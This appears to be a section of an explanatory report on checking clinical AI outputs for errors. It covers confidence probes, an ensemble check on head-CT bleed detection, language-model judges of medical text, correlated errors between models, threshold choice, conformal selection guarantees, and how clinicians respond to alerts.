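The brain MRI study shows that high confidence can indicate a right answer in one group of people and a wrong answer in another. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 0.97 when it reported an abnormality and 0.905 when it reported none. Among the treated patients, 70% of the slices showed an abnormality, and the model's positive answers were right more often than its negative ones, so high confidence was a weak sign that an answer was right. Among healthy volunteers, the researchers counted every positive answer as an error, so high confidence was a sign that an answer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.82 between confidence and being right. A detector trained on the patients to treat high confidence as a sign of a right answer would have accepted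 the wrong answers about the volunteers.

Probes also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Mishra and colleagues trained theirs on questions from one medical exam. The AUC fell by about 0.03 on specialties absent from the training data and by about 0.10 when the same questions were written in a different style, such as a clinician's shorthand. On two other sets of exam questions, it fell by 0.12 and 0.21. The researchers rewrote questions from the harder set in the format of the original exam and found that the difference in format did not explain the drop. They conclude that the probes had partly learned the peculiarities of one dataset.

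Detectors also do worse on kinds of error that were missing from their training data, even if the patients stay the same. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) trained two detectors on radiology reports into which the researchers had inserted errors, some of which replaced one severity word with another. When the researchers left certain pairs of words out of the training data, the share of errors involving those pairs that the detectors caught fell by 1.5 to 26 percentage points, depending on the pair and the detector.

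Flagging every case from an unfamiliar source would flag some correct outputs and miss some errors. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that models outlined some scans from unfamiliar sources well and failed on some scans from the same source as the training data.

Retraining the detector on local cases can help. Dvijotham and colleagues tested an AI on a US population it had not been trained on, where it was less accurate. They left the AI unchanged and tuned only CoDoC, using 8,783 local cases that included 139 cancers. The combination then found 56.9% of cancers in the test set, compared with 50.0% for the radiologists and 48.3% for the AI alone, at a similar specificity. They also report an improvement after tuning on only 40 cases from a new site. But local tuning depends on confirmed outcomes, which can take years. In the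 UK data, researchers followed women for 39 months to establish who had cancer, so a rule tuned in the same way would be based on scans more than three years old.

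## Using other models in place of an absent expert

A hospital cannot compare a model's output with an expert's answer when no expert has assessed the case. Training an error detector is also difficult if the primary model is a closed product without a large collection of known errors. Some developers therefore use other models in place of the expert. They either run the case through several models built for the same task, as in the head-CT check, or use a language model to judge the output.

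The need is most obvious in radiology. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, according to the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). Most of the products in use lack robust monitoring.

### Five networks checking a commercial product

Fang and colleagues built their head-CT check, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, from five neural networks with different architectures. All five learned to detect bleeding from the same public collection of 18,370 scans, and the labels on those scans are the check's only source of expert judgement.

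For a new scan, the agreement level is the share of the five networks whose reading matches the product's, from 0% to 100%. The check converts this into advice about how much confidence the reading deserves:

| Product's reading | Higher confidence | Similar confidence | Lower confidence (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 networks agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

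The researchers chose these thresholds with advice from radiologists, after seeing how accurate the product was at each level of agreement. They tested the check on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong 8.5% of the time when all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed, so agreement was informative. Fang and colleagues say that the check failed alongside the product in only 4% of cases (the 138 scans in the top right of the table). But the check can fail this way only when the product is wrong, and the product was right about most of the 2,919 scans. All five networks agreed with 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%.

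Many of the other 454 errors also went unflagged, because a flag requires more than one network to disagree. Judging from the published gains in accuracy, only about 120 of the 592 errors, or a fifth, fell into the lower-confidence group. The rest of the 454 received the "similar confidence" label.

Of the 138 errors with full agreement, 117 were missed bleeds. The product missed 532 bleeds in total, so all five networks also missed 22% of them. The published gains imply that all five found about 100 others, or 19%. If each network had independently had an even chance of finding each of these bleeds, all five would have found only about 17 of them, and all five would have missed only about 17. The networks evidently tend to succeed or fail together. Agreement was higher for larger bleeds, and the errors with full agreement mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that resemble bleeding,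 such as calcium deposits.

### When the flags were worth raising

Fang and colleagues also resampled the scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% and 5% of patients have a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist would correct every flagged error, and calculated how much the accuracy of each type of reading would improve. They compared that gain with the rate of false alarms. The last column below is an estimate derived from their figures:

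| Patients with a bleed | Product's reading | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% | 10 |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% | 11 |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 |

They conclude that flags on "bleed" readings were worthwhile in all three settings, but flags on "no bleed" readings were worthwhile only when 30% of patients had bleeds. When fewer patients have bleeds, there are fewer missed bleeds to find and more correct "no bleed" readings that can cause false alarms.

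The gain and the false-alarm rates are not quite comparable, because the gain is relative to the accuracy of one type of reading, whereas the false-alarm rates are consistent with each other only if they are shares of all scans. A rate of 1.4% therefore means 14 false alarms per 1,000 scans. Per 1,000 scans, flags on "no bleed" readings caught 23 errors for 11 false alarms at 30%, 11 for 13 at 15%, and 4 for 14 at 5%. Flags on "bleed" readings at 30% caught about 8 errors for 9 false alarms, a weaker result than the percentages suggest. A hospital might still accept 14 unnecessary second looks to find four missed bleeds, since a missed bleed can be fatal.

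At Stanford, about 35% of in-patient scans showed a bleed, compared with 9% of out-patient scans and 6.5% of emergency department scans. By the researchers' criterion, flagging "no bleed" readings would mainly be worthwhile for in-patients.

Adding networks improved the check, up to about four or five. More training scans also helped, but less so after about 10,000. At 5% prevalence, however, large networks trained on the whole collection did worse than those trained on a quarter of it, possibly because they had adapted to a collection in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. Each new task would need its own labelled scans. Fang and colleagues also report in their policy brief that the check performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups.

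Nobody outside the company knows whether the commercial product was trained on the same public scans as the networks that check it. The researchers therefore also tested an open-source model, training it on half of the public scans and the five networks on the other half. The results were similar, but both halves came from the same collection, so any systematic mistake in its labels could affect both.

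### Language models that judge medical text

Two good summaries of the same patient can use different words, so they cannot simply be checked for a match like two readings of a scan. Someone usually has to read such text against the source, and doctors cannot do this for everything that models write. One company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week, according to Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. Developers increasingly give the job to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output.

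MedVAL, a method for training such judges, needs no labels from physicians. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*. A language model first writes an ordinary output, such as a summary of a radiology report. It then writes another version into which the researchers have asked it to insert errors at a randomly chosen level, *δ*. The levels are 0 (no meaningful errors), 0.33, 0.67 and 1 (errors that could lead to unsafe decisions). A validator model grades both versions on the same scale. If *c* is its grade for the ordinary version and *a* its grade for the altered one, the consistency score is:

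1 − [*c*² + (*a* − *δ*)² + (*a* − *c* − *δ*)²] / 6

The researchers keep an example only if it scores at least 0.9 and then train the judge on the texts and the validator's grades. Suppose they requested errors at level 0.67 and the validator gave the ordinary version a 0. A grade of 0.33 for the altered version would produce a score of 0.96, so they would keep the example, while a grade of 0 would produce a score of 0.85, so they would discard it.

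By default, GPT-4o both writes and grades the examples. If it inserts a serious error that it cannot detect afterwards, the filter removes the example. If it makes an unintended error in the ordinary version and fails to detect it, the text can stay in the training set as an example of a correct output. Both effects could lead the new judge to miss the errors that GPT-4o misses.

The researchers measured the judges against grades that twelve physicians gave to 840 test outputs. Training raised the judges' average F1 score for classifying outputs as safe or unsafe from 66% to 83%. F1 combines the share of unsafe outputs that a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. Most of the improvement came from small models. Llama-3.2-3B caught 9% of unsafe outputs before training and 92% after, but its false alarms rose from 4% to 44% of safe outputs. GPT-4o, the strongest model before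 training, went from catching 84% of unsafe outputs to 79%, while its false alarms fell from 14% to 9%.

Aali and colleagues report that GPT-4o was statistically "non-inferior" to a single human expert, based on the 90 outputs that more than one physician had graded. They compared the grades of the model and of one randomly chosen physician with the majority view, and found that the model's F1 score was no more than 0.05 below the physician's. The physician had an advantage because their own grade counted towards the majority. But the researchers created the test outputs with the same kind of instructions to insert errors that they used for the training examples, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that models make without such instructions.

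### Where judge models go wrong

An audit at a German university hospital was much less favourable. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six models with downloadable weights against clinical experts. In one test, the experts and a model judge each chose between two discharge summaries for the same patient on several criteria. Replacing the expert panel with one of the best-aligned model judges changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 58.4%).

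Some of those changes arose because the judge never declared a tie, whereas the experts did so in 8% of comparisons. The judge also chose the summary written by a person less often than the experts did, in 66% of comparisons rather than 85%. When the researchers reversed the order of the two summaries, the six judges changed their choice 17% to 34% of the time.

In another test, closer to flagging, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive judge missed 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical, and it also raised many false alarms. At the other extreme, MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, missed 87% with one set of instructions.

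Developers often try to make judges more consistent by giving them a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a model's answers to medical questions from three public benchmarks. One error was inserted into a copy of each answer, and a judge scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially unchanged. Even on the benchmark with the best result, the AUC for ranking the original answer above the altered copy was only 0.599.

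Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their assessments they judged that the error would have changed the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they most consistently considered consequential, yet rubrics were especially bad at catching them. A rubric's author may include the right drug as a criterion but not think to list the dose. Criteria written for the particular question worked better than generic ones (AUC of 0.61 versus 0.54).

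Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight judge designs detected added or altered content in clinical notes well, but could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another study they cite, on pediatric decision support, judges given a pass-or-fail instruction passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

### How often models make the same error

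Several judges can still miss an error if they all have the same weakness. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of case that the primary model and the error detector both get wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If *p* and *q* are their error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

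*pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

The same formula applies to any yes/no check. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model made 50 errors and the expert made 100, and only 5 coincided when the errors were independent. If a second model with the expert's error rate replaced the expert, and its errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the primary model's, about 25 errors would coincide and the check would catch only about half of the primary model's errors.

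Correlations of this size are common. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge claims from five datasets. After correcting for the models' tendency to accept claims, the average correlation between models was 0.25, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false.

Models often give the same wrong answer even when several are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A Google model and a Writer model did so in more than 99.8% of such cases, although there is no publicly known connection between them. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's.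 This tended to overrate models less accurate than the one doing the marking, because any mistake the two shared was marked as right.

Polling more models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* is as informative as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] independent judges, which is 2.18 for this panel. At the same correlation, no number of judges would be as informative as three independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

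On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

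### Why agreement between experts is usually stronger evidence

The available comparisons suggest that people's judgements overlap less than those of models, though human experts share blind spots too. A whole team of call workers at a child-abuse hotline, for example, may have the same prejudice.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes most sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

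*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using reviews of scientific papers. Forty-five scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some written by the journals' human reviewers and others by three AI models. Two AI reviewers' criticisms of the same paper overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer added less that was new than a second human did. These figures include valid criticisms, so they measure similarity of viewpoint, not shared error. The best AI reviewer outscored the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, and about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned.

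One reason for the similarity is that models often learn from overlapping data. They may also develop similar preferences. In the German audit, a model that had written the discharge summaries also served as a judge, but Pakull and colleagues found that other judges favoured the model-written summaries even more than it did. They suggest that all the judges reward surface features typical of text from language models.

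Models used to check one another also usually receive the same input. The five head-CT networks receive only the scan, so a sixth would add another prediction from the same pixels, whereas a radiologist may also know the patient's history.

This advantage is smaller when the scan itself is hard to read. Fang and colleagues note that the cases where their check failed were typically hard for human radiologists too. An expert might also have missed some of the 117 bleeds that the product and all five networks missed, so that count somewhat overstates how many more bleeds the hospital misses by using networks instead of a person.

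### Reducing shared errors

Choosing a checking model from a different company does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also tested probes on the models' internal values. Pairing probes on models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first model's can still share as many of them if it is less accurate.

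Better accuracy reduces shared errors more reliably. Using probes instead of the models' written answers lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after accounting for whether they shared a maker or architecture.

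The share of false claims that both models accepted varied far more between individual pairs than between these averages, from 0.5% to 29%. A hospital would therefore do better to measure shared errors on its own labelled cases than to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so two models that accept the same pair share an error. After the correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are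 consistent.

In the same study, a detector trained to find shared errors among the claims that two models accepted had an AUC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. It did no better reading the internal values of both models than reading those of one.

Giving the checker new information is more promising. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of answers in which the rubric had scored the original and the altered version the same. They had a model check each claim against search results, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so it is unclear how many of the flags were false alarms.

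A team can also create shared blind spots by using the judge model to improve the primary model. If developers keep whichever version the judge scores highest, they favour outputs whose errors the judge does not detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend that clinicians who have not seen the judge's scores compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development.

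## Setting the threshold: missed errors, false alarms and guarantees

Detectors that rely on past decisions, a trained model or a panel of networks usually produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

*Sensitivity* is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Both depend on the detector and its threshold. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, also depends on how often the primary model makes errors.

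### Why better models have less trustworthy flags

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs from a primary model that is wrong 10% of the time, and from a better one that is wrong 1% of the time:

| | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 |
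| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Flags that are right | 64% | 14% |
| Unflagged outputs that are wrong | 2.3% | 0.2% |

If *e* is the primary model's error rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value is *es* / [*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Flags therefore become less trustworthy as the primary model improves, just as disagreements with an expert do, even though the detector has not changed. Patients are better off, because the detector misses only two errors instead of 20. But staff used to flags being right about two times in three would now find six out of seven wrong. To keep 64% of flags right, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

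The detector's sensitivity may also fall. If the improved model no longer makes obvious mistakes, its remaining errors may be the hardest to detect. At a sensitivity of 50%, only 9% of the flags on the improved model would mark real errors.

The same arithmetic explains why flags on "no bleed" readings in the head-CT check lost value as bleeds became rarer. It also helps explain why the prescription systems whose alerts were mostly valid flagged well under 1% of orders. To estimate how many flags will be right, a hospital needs both the vendor's figures for sensitivity and false alarms and the primary model's error rate on the hospital's own patients.

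### What a missed error costs

A missed error usually does more harm than a needless review. Let *M* be the extra cost of missing an error instead of catching it, and *R* the cost of a needless review. If the probability that an output is wrong is *p*, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

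If a missed error is 50 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold for flagging an output is a 1/51 probability of error, or about 2%. The hospital should then flag an output even if it is 97% likely to be correct.

Many detectors' scores are not reliable probabilities. A hospital can instead compare a few thresholds on cases where it knows the right answer. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the earlier example raises the sensitivity from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The table gives the cost per 1,000 outputs, counting a needless review as 1 and a missed error as 50:

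| Policy | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 5,000 | 500 |
| Higher threshold | 1,045 | 150 |
| Lower threshold | 430 | 223 |
| Review everything | 900 | 990 |

The lower threshold is better for the weaker model and the higher threshold for the stronger one. With the weaker model, reviewing everything would be cheaper than using the higher threshold. These figures assume that a review always catches the error and that the hospital has enough staff to do the reviews.

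A hospital may also be unable to put a number on the harm of a missed bleed. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* describes a framework, SA-ROC, that uses targets instead. The model rules disease in or out when its score is high or low enough, and people review the cases in between, the "Gray Zone". The user sets any two of three quantities: how reliable the model must be when ruling disease in, how reliable it must be when ruling it out, and how many cases people can review. The framework then calculates the best achievable value of the third.

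### Error against coverage

A hospital can compare all possible thresholds by plotting the error rate against *coverage*, the share of cases in which it uses the model's output without review. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the researchers draw this curve by sorting the test cases from least to most uncertain and calculating the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on up to the full set. If the uncertainty score is useless, the curve stays roughly flat at the model's overall error rate, whereas with a perfect score the error rate stays at zero until coverage equals the model's accuracy.

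*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* gives one point on such a curve. A model that sorted 1,000 brain images into four classes got 34 wrong. The researchers withheld its answer if its highest class probability was below 0.6 or if its probabilities were too spread out across the classes. This removed 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, and lowered the error rate from 3.40% for all the images to 2.24% for the rest. The positive predictive value was good, at two-thirds, but 22 of the 34 errors went unflagged.

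Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *DEGRE*, which trains a small network to decide when to reject the joint answer of several models, cut this area by 68.2% on twelve sets of medical images. But a hospital uses only one point on the curve. A method could shrink the area mainly by reducing errors at 30% coverage, which would not help a hospital that wants to automate 90% of its cases.

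The curve is also an estimate from one set of test cases. If a hospital picks the point where the error rate was 5% on those cases, the rate on new patients may be higher, because the 5% may have been partly luck.

### Conformal alignment step by step

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) presents a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The procedure selects outputs that people can use without review and leaves the rest to experts. It limits the expected share of bad outputs among those selected.

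The user first has to define when an output agrees with an expert's. In the paper's medical experiment, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays that radiologists had already described in their own reports. A program called CheXbert converted each report into a list of 14 findings, each marked as present or not. The model's report counted as aligned if at least 12 of the 14 entries matched the radiologist's.

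The researchers then split the cases with known answers into a training set and a calibration set. On the training set, they fitted a simple model to predict whether a report would be aligned, using only information available without a radiologist. For example, they had the primary model write ten reports on the same X-ray and measured how similar these were. The simple model gives each case a score, and a higher score means that alignment is more likely.

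The next step compares each new case with the calibration cases that failed, meaning those whose reports were not aligned:

*p* = (1 + number of failed calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration cases)

A small *p* means that few failures scored as high as the new case.

Finally, the user chooses *α*, the tolerated share of bad outputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then ranks the *m* new cases from the smallest *p* to the largest and selects every case up to and including the last rank *k* at which *p* is no more than *αk*/*m*.

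Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and 100 new reports, and *α* is 10%. If 29 failed calibration cases score at least as high as the new report ranked 40th, its *p* is 30/1,000, or 0.03. The limit at that rank is 0.10 × 40/100, or 0.04, so the report passes. If no later report meets its own limit, the procedure selects the top 40. Judging by the calibration cases, about 3% of all reports fail and still score this high, which would be about three of the 100 new reports. Those three would make up 7.5% of the 40 selected, within the tolerated 10%.

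Gui and colleagues prove that the expected share of bad outputs among those selected, the *false discovery rate*, is at most *α*. The proof works for any primary model and any score. It mainly requires the calibration cases and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same population and their order carries no information. If the score is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the procedure selects few outputs or none. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, which here are good outputs that the procedure leaves for experts to review.

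In the X-ray experiment, the average share of unaligned reports among those selected stayed at or below the target over 500 repetitions. About 500 cases with known answers were enough for the procedure to work well, and adding more helped only slightly.

In tests on trivia questions with a target of 5%, the procedure selected almost none of the answers from OPT-13B, an older language model that was wrong about half the time. With LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, it selected half of the correct answers. With a better primary model, flags are less trustworthy, but more outputs pass without review. When the researchers simply accepted every answer that the model itself rated at least 95% likely to be true, more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong.

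### Agreement is not truth

The guarantee covers only the chosen definition of agreement. A report could omit a collapsed lung, wrongly include a broken rib and still match the radiologist's on 12 of the 14 findings. The radiologist's report may also be wrong.

Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues examined both problems in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026). Two radiologists compared 970 reports written by the MedGemma model with the X-rays from 97 examinations. For each of 12 categories, such as pneumonia, they recorded whether it was relevant for the patient and whether the report was correct about it. A report was admissible if it was correct about every relevant category, and 39% of the reports met this standard.

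Agreement with the original report, as measured by CheXbert, did not predict the radiologists' verdicts (correlation −0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09). GREEN, a metric that focuses on clinically significant errors, had a correlation of 0.70 with the verdicts. The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 original reports inadmissible, so a model's report could match the original perfectly and still be unsafe to use.

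Kontogeorgis and colleagues scored agreement on the findings marked as present, so they did not test Gui and colleagues' exact 12-of-14 rule. The 97 examinations were those the radiologists had time to finish, not a random sample. Still, both studies used the same program and the same public collection of X-rays, and Gui and colleagues themselves note that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest using human labels instead.

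Kontogeorgis and colleagues also calibrated two other conformal methods with CheXbert and tested them against the radiologists' verdicts. Both methods return several candidate reports for each X-ray and were meant to include at least one admissible report 70% of the time. One fell slightly short, at 67–68%, with about five candidates per X-ray. The other reached 75–76% but returned nearly all of the ten available reports. Returning all ten would have included an admissible report 77% of the time.

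### Averages over cases, patients and calibration sets

The guarantee applies to the selected batch as a whole, not to each output separately. In the example with 40 selected reports, suppose the report ranked 20th had a *p* of 0.005. The expected number of bad reports would be about 0.5 in the top 20 and 2.5 in the next 20. The failure rate in the lower half would be 12.5%, above the tolerated 10%, even though the whole batch meets the target.

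Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. If 3% of 900 selected reports on routine patients and 20% of 100 selected reports on intensive care patients are bad, the overall rate is 4.7%, which is within a hospital's 5% target. The hospital could calibrate each group separately, but would need enough labelled cases from each.

Separate calibration can also matter for different kinds of text. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) tested language models that extract facts from drug labels and radiology reports, and found that the relationship between the models' confidence and their accuracy was very different for the two kinds of document. According to the paper, the guarantee may fail even within one kind of document if some drug types or report formats are systematically harder than others.

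A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an update to the primary model can violate the exchangeability condition. The procedure would not detect the change by itself, because it receives no information on whether the new outputs are correct. The hospital would have to collect new calibration cases.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets a hospital might draw, and most hospitals would draw only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, demonstrated the problem with a related method, which lists possible tissue types for each microscope image and should include the right one at least 90% of the time. When each calibration set had only ten images, 19% of the sets produced a rate below 85%.

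That result is close to what simple probability predicts. With ten images and a 90% target, the method bases its cut-off on the hardest of the ten. The chance that all ten come from the easiest 85% of images is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, in which case the cut-off is too lenient. With 200 calibration images, the shortfall disappeared. Conformal alignment's guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so a hospital with very few labelled cases could likewise draw an unlucky calibration set.

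Finally, the average counts a batch with no selected outputs as having no bad ones. If the procedure selects something in only half of all batches, the share of selected outputs that are bad could average twice the target in those batches.

### Single cases and graded harms

Hospitals usually receive scans one at a time. Running the procedure separately on each scan with *α* at 5% would guarantee only that at most 5% of all scans are both selected and wrong. If the procedure selected 10% of scans, half of those could be wrong. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adapts the method to cases that arrive in sequence. It adjusts the limit for each new case and updates the calibration set as feedback arrives, which requires someone to keep finding out which outputs were right.

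Conformal alignment also treats all bad outputs as equally bad. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends it to harms measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a missed collapsed lung could count far more than a missed minor bone change. The paper's method, SCoRE, can limit either the total harm from the outputs it selects or the average harm per selected output.

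The choice between limiting total harm and limiting average harm matters when the method selects few outputs. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive and the limit is 0.02. A limit on total harm allows 20 units across the batch, so if the method selects only 100 reports, their harm could average 0.2. A limit on average harm would hold that average to 0.02, or two units in all. Bai and Jin recommend limiting the total when there is a fixed budget for harm, and the average when only low-risk outputs should go through.

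To limit the total, SCoRE uses the calibration cases to give each new output a non-negative number *E*. The method constructs *E* so that the product *LE* averages at most 1, where *L* is the unknown harm from using the output. It then selects only outputs with *E* of at least 1/*α*. For those outputs, *L* is no greater than *αLE*, so the expected harm per incoming case is at most *α*. Bai and Jin also extend the method to *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case's features and its outcome does not.

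### Tests on medical data

*Act or Defer* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes StratCP, which applies the same kind of selection to medical diagnosis. It selects patients whose predictions are safe enough to act on. For the others, it gives a list of possible diagnoses that should include the right one 95% of the time. The patients it defers tend to be harder to diagnose, so it calibrates these lists only on past cases that it would also have deferred.

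The researchers set a limit of 5% wrong among the selected predictions. On retinal images showing 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119 patients, with 4.8% of the predictions wrong, while a standard conformal method selected 98, with 4.0% wrong. StratCP also predicted from tissue slides whether brain tumours had a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects the diagnosis. Of the tumours it selected as having the mutation, 4.6% did not have it, compared with 9.6% for the standard method. A laboratory can test for the mutation, so this guarantee can apply to the tumour's actual mutation status instead of agreement with an expert's opinion.

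A version for health records, also called *Act or Defer*, controls the error rate separately for each predicted outcome, which prevents a low error rate on common outcomes from masking a high one on rare outcomes. Its largest gains were on rarer and more serious outcomes. However, it does not control the error rate within particular groups of patients.

Another system, TRUECAM, provides adjustable accuracy guarantees for identifying types of lung cancer from tissue slides. According to Technology Networks' *New Framework Renders AI Trustworthy for Cancer Subtyping*, it also screens out slides unlike those the model is meant to handle. The researchers tested it on images from two research consortia and a hospital in Hong Kong.

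Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, estimate that StratCP could save about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 per patient with a common type of aggressive brain tumour, because some patients would not need genetic tests. They leave prospective trials to future work, so these savings are projections. The error rates come from existing data, not from patients whose doctors acted on StratCP's selections.

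## How people respond to flags and to their absence

Tests on existing data show which outputs a detector would flag, but not what a user would do next. Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist would correct every error that their head-CT check flagged. A real user may heed or dismiss a correct flag, may change a right answer because of a false alarm, and may accept an error that the detector missed. Some users would also have caught the error without a flag, so a fair test needs to compare users who see flags with users who don't.

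### An experiment that measured all four outcomes

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient had a list of requested medicines, one of which was clearly dangerous for that patient. Three patients were presented with no alert system, three with an alert that marked the dangerous medicine, and three with a system that missed it and raised an alert about a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and gave them a drug reference for checking.

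| What the student did | With alerts | With no alert system |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a dangerous medicine that an alert had marked | 91.7% | 50.9% |
| Prescribed it despite the alert | 8.3% | 49.1% |
| Left out a safe medicine after a false alarm | 64.3% | 7.4% |
| Prescribed a dangerous medicine that no alert had marked | 77.8% | 49.1% |

The participants were students, and the alerts were about a list of requests rather than a model's recommendations. Still, the task is much like checking a model's recommendations with an error detector.

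Correct alerts worked very well. But when the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine, the students missed it far more often than when they knew nothing was checking their work. This is fairly direct evidence that people look less carefully when they expect a warning and none appears.

The size of the effect is uncertain because every scenario with a missed error also contained a false alarm. A student who had just removed the wrong medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The 77.8% therefore combines the effect of a missing alert about one medicine with the effect of a distracting alert about another.

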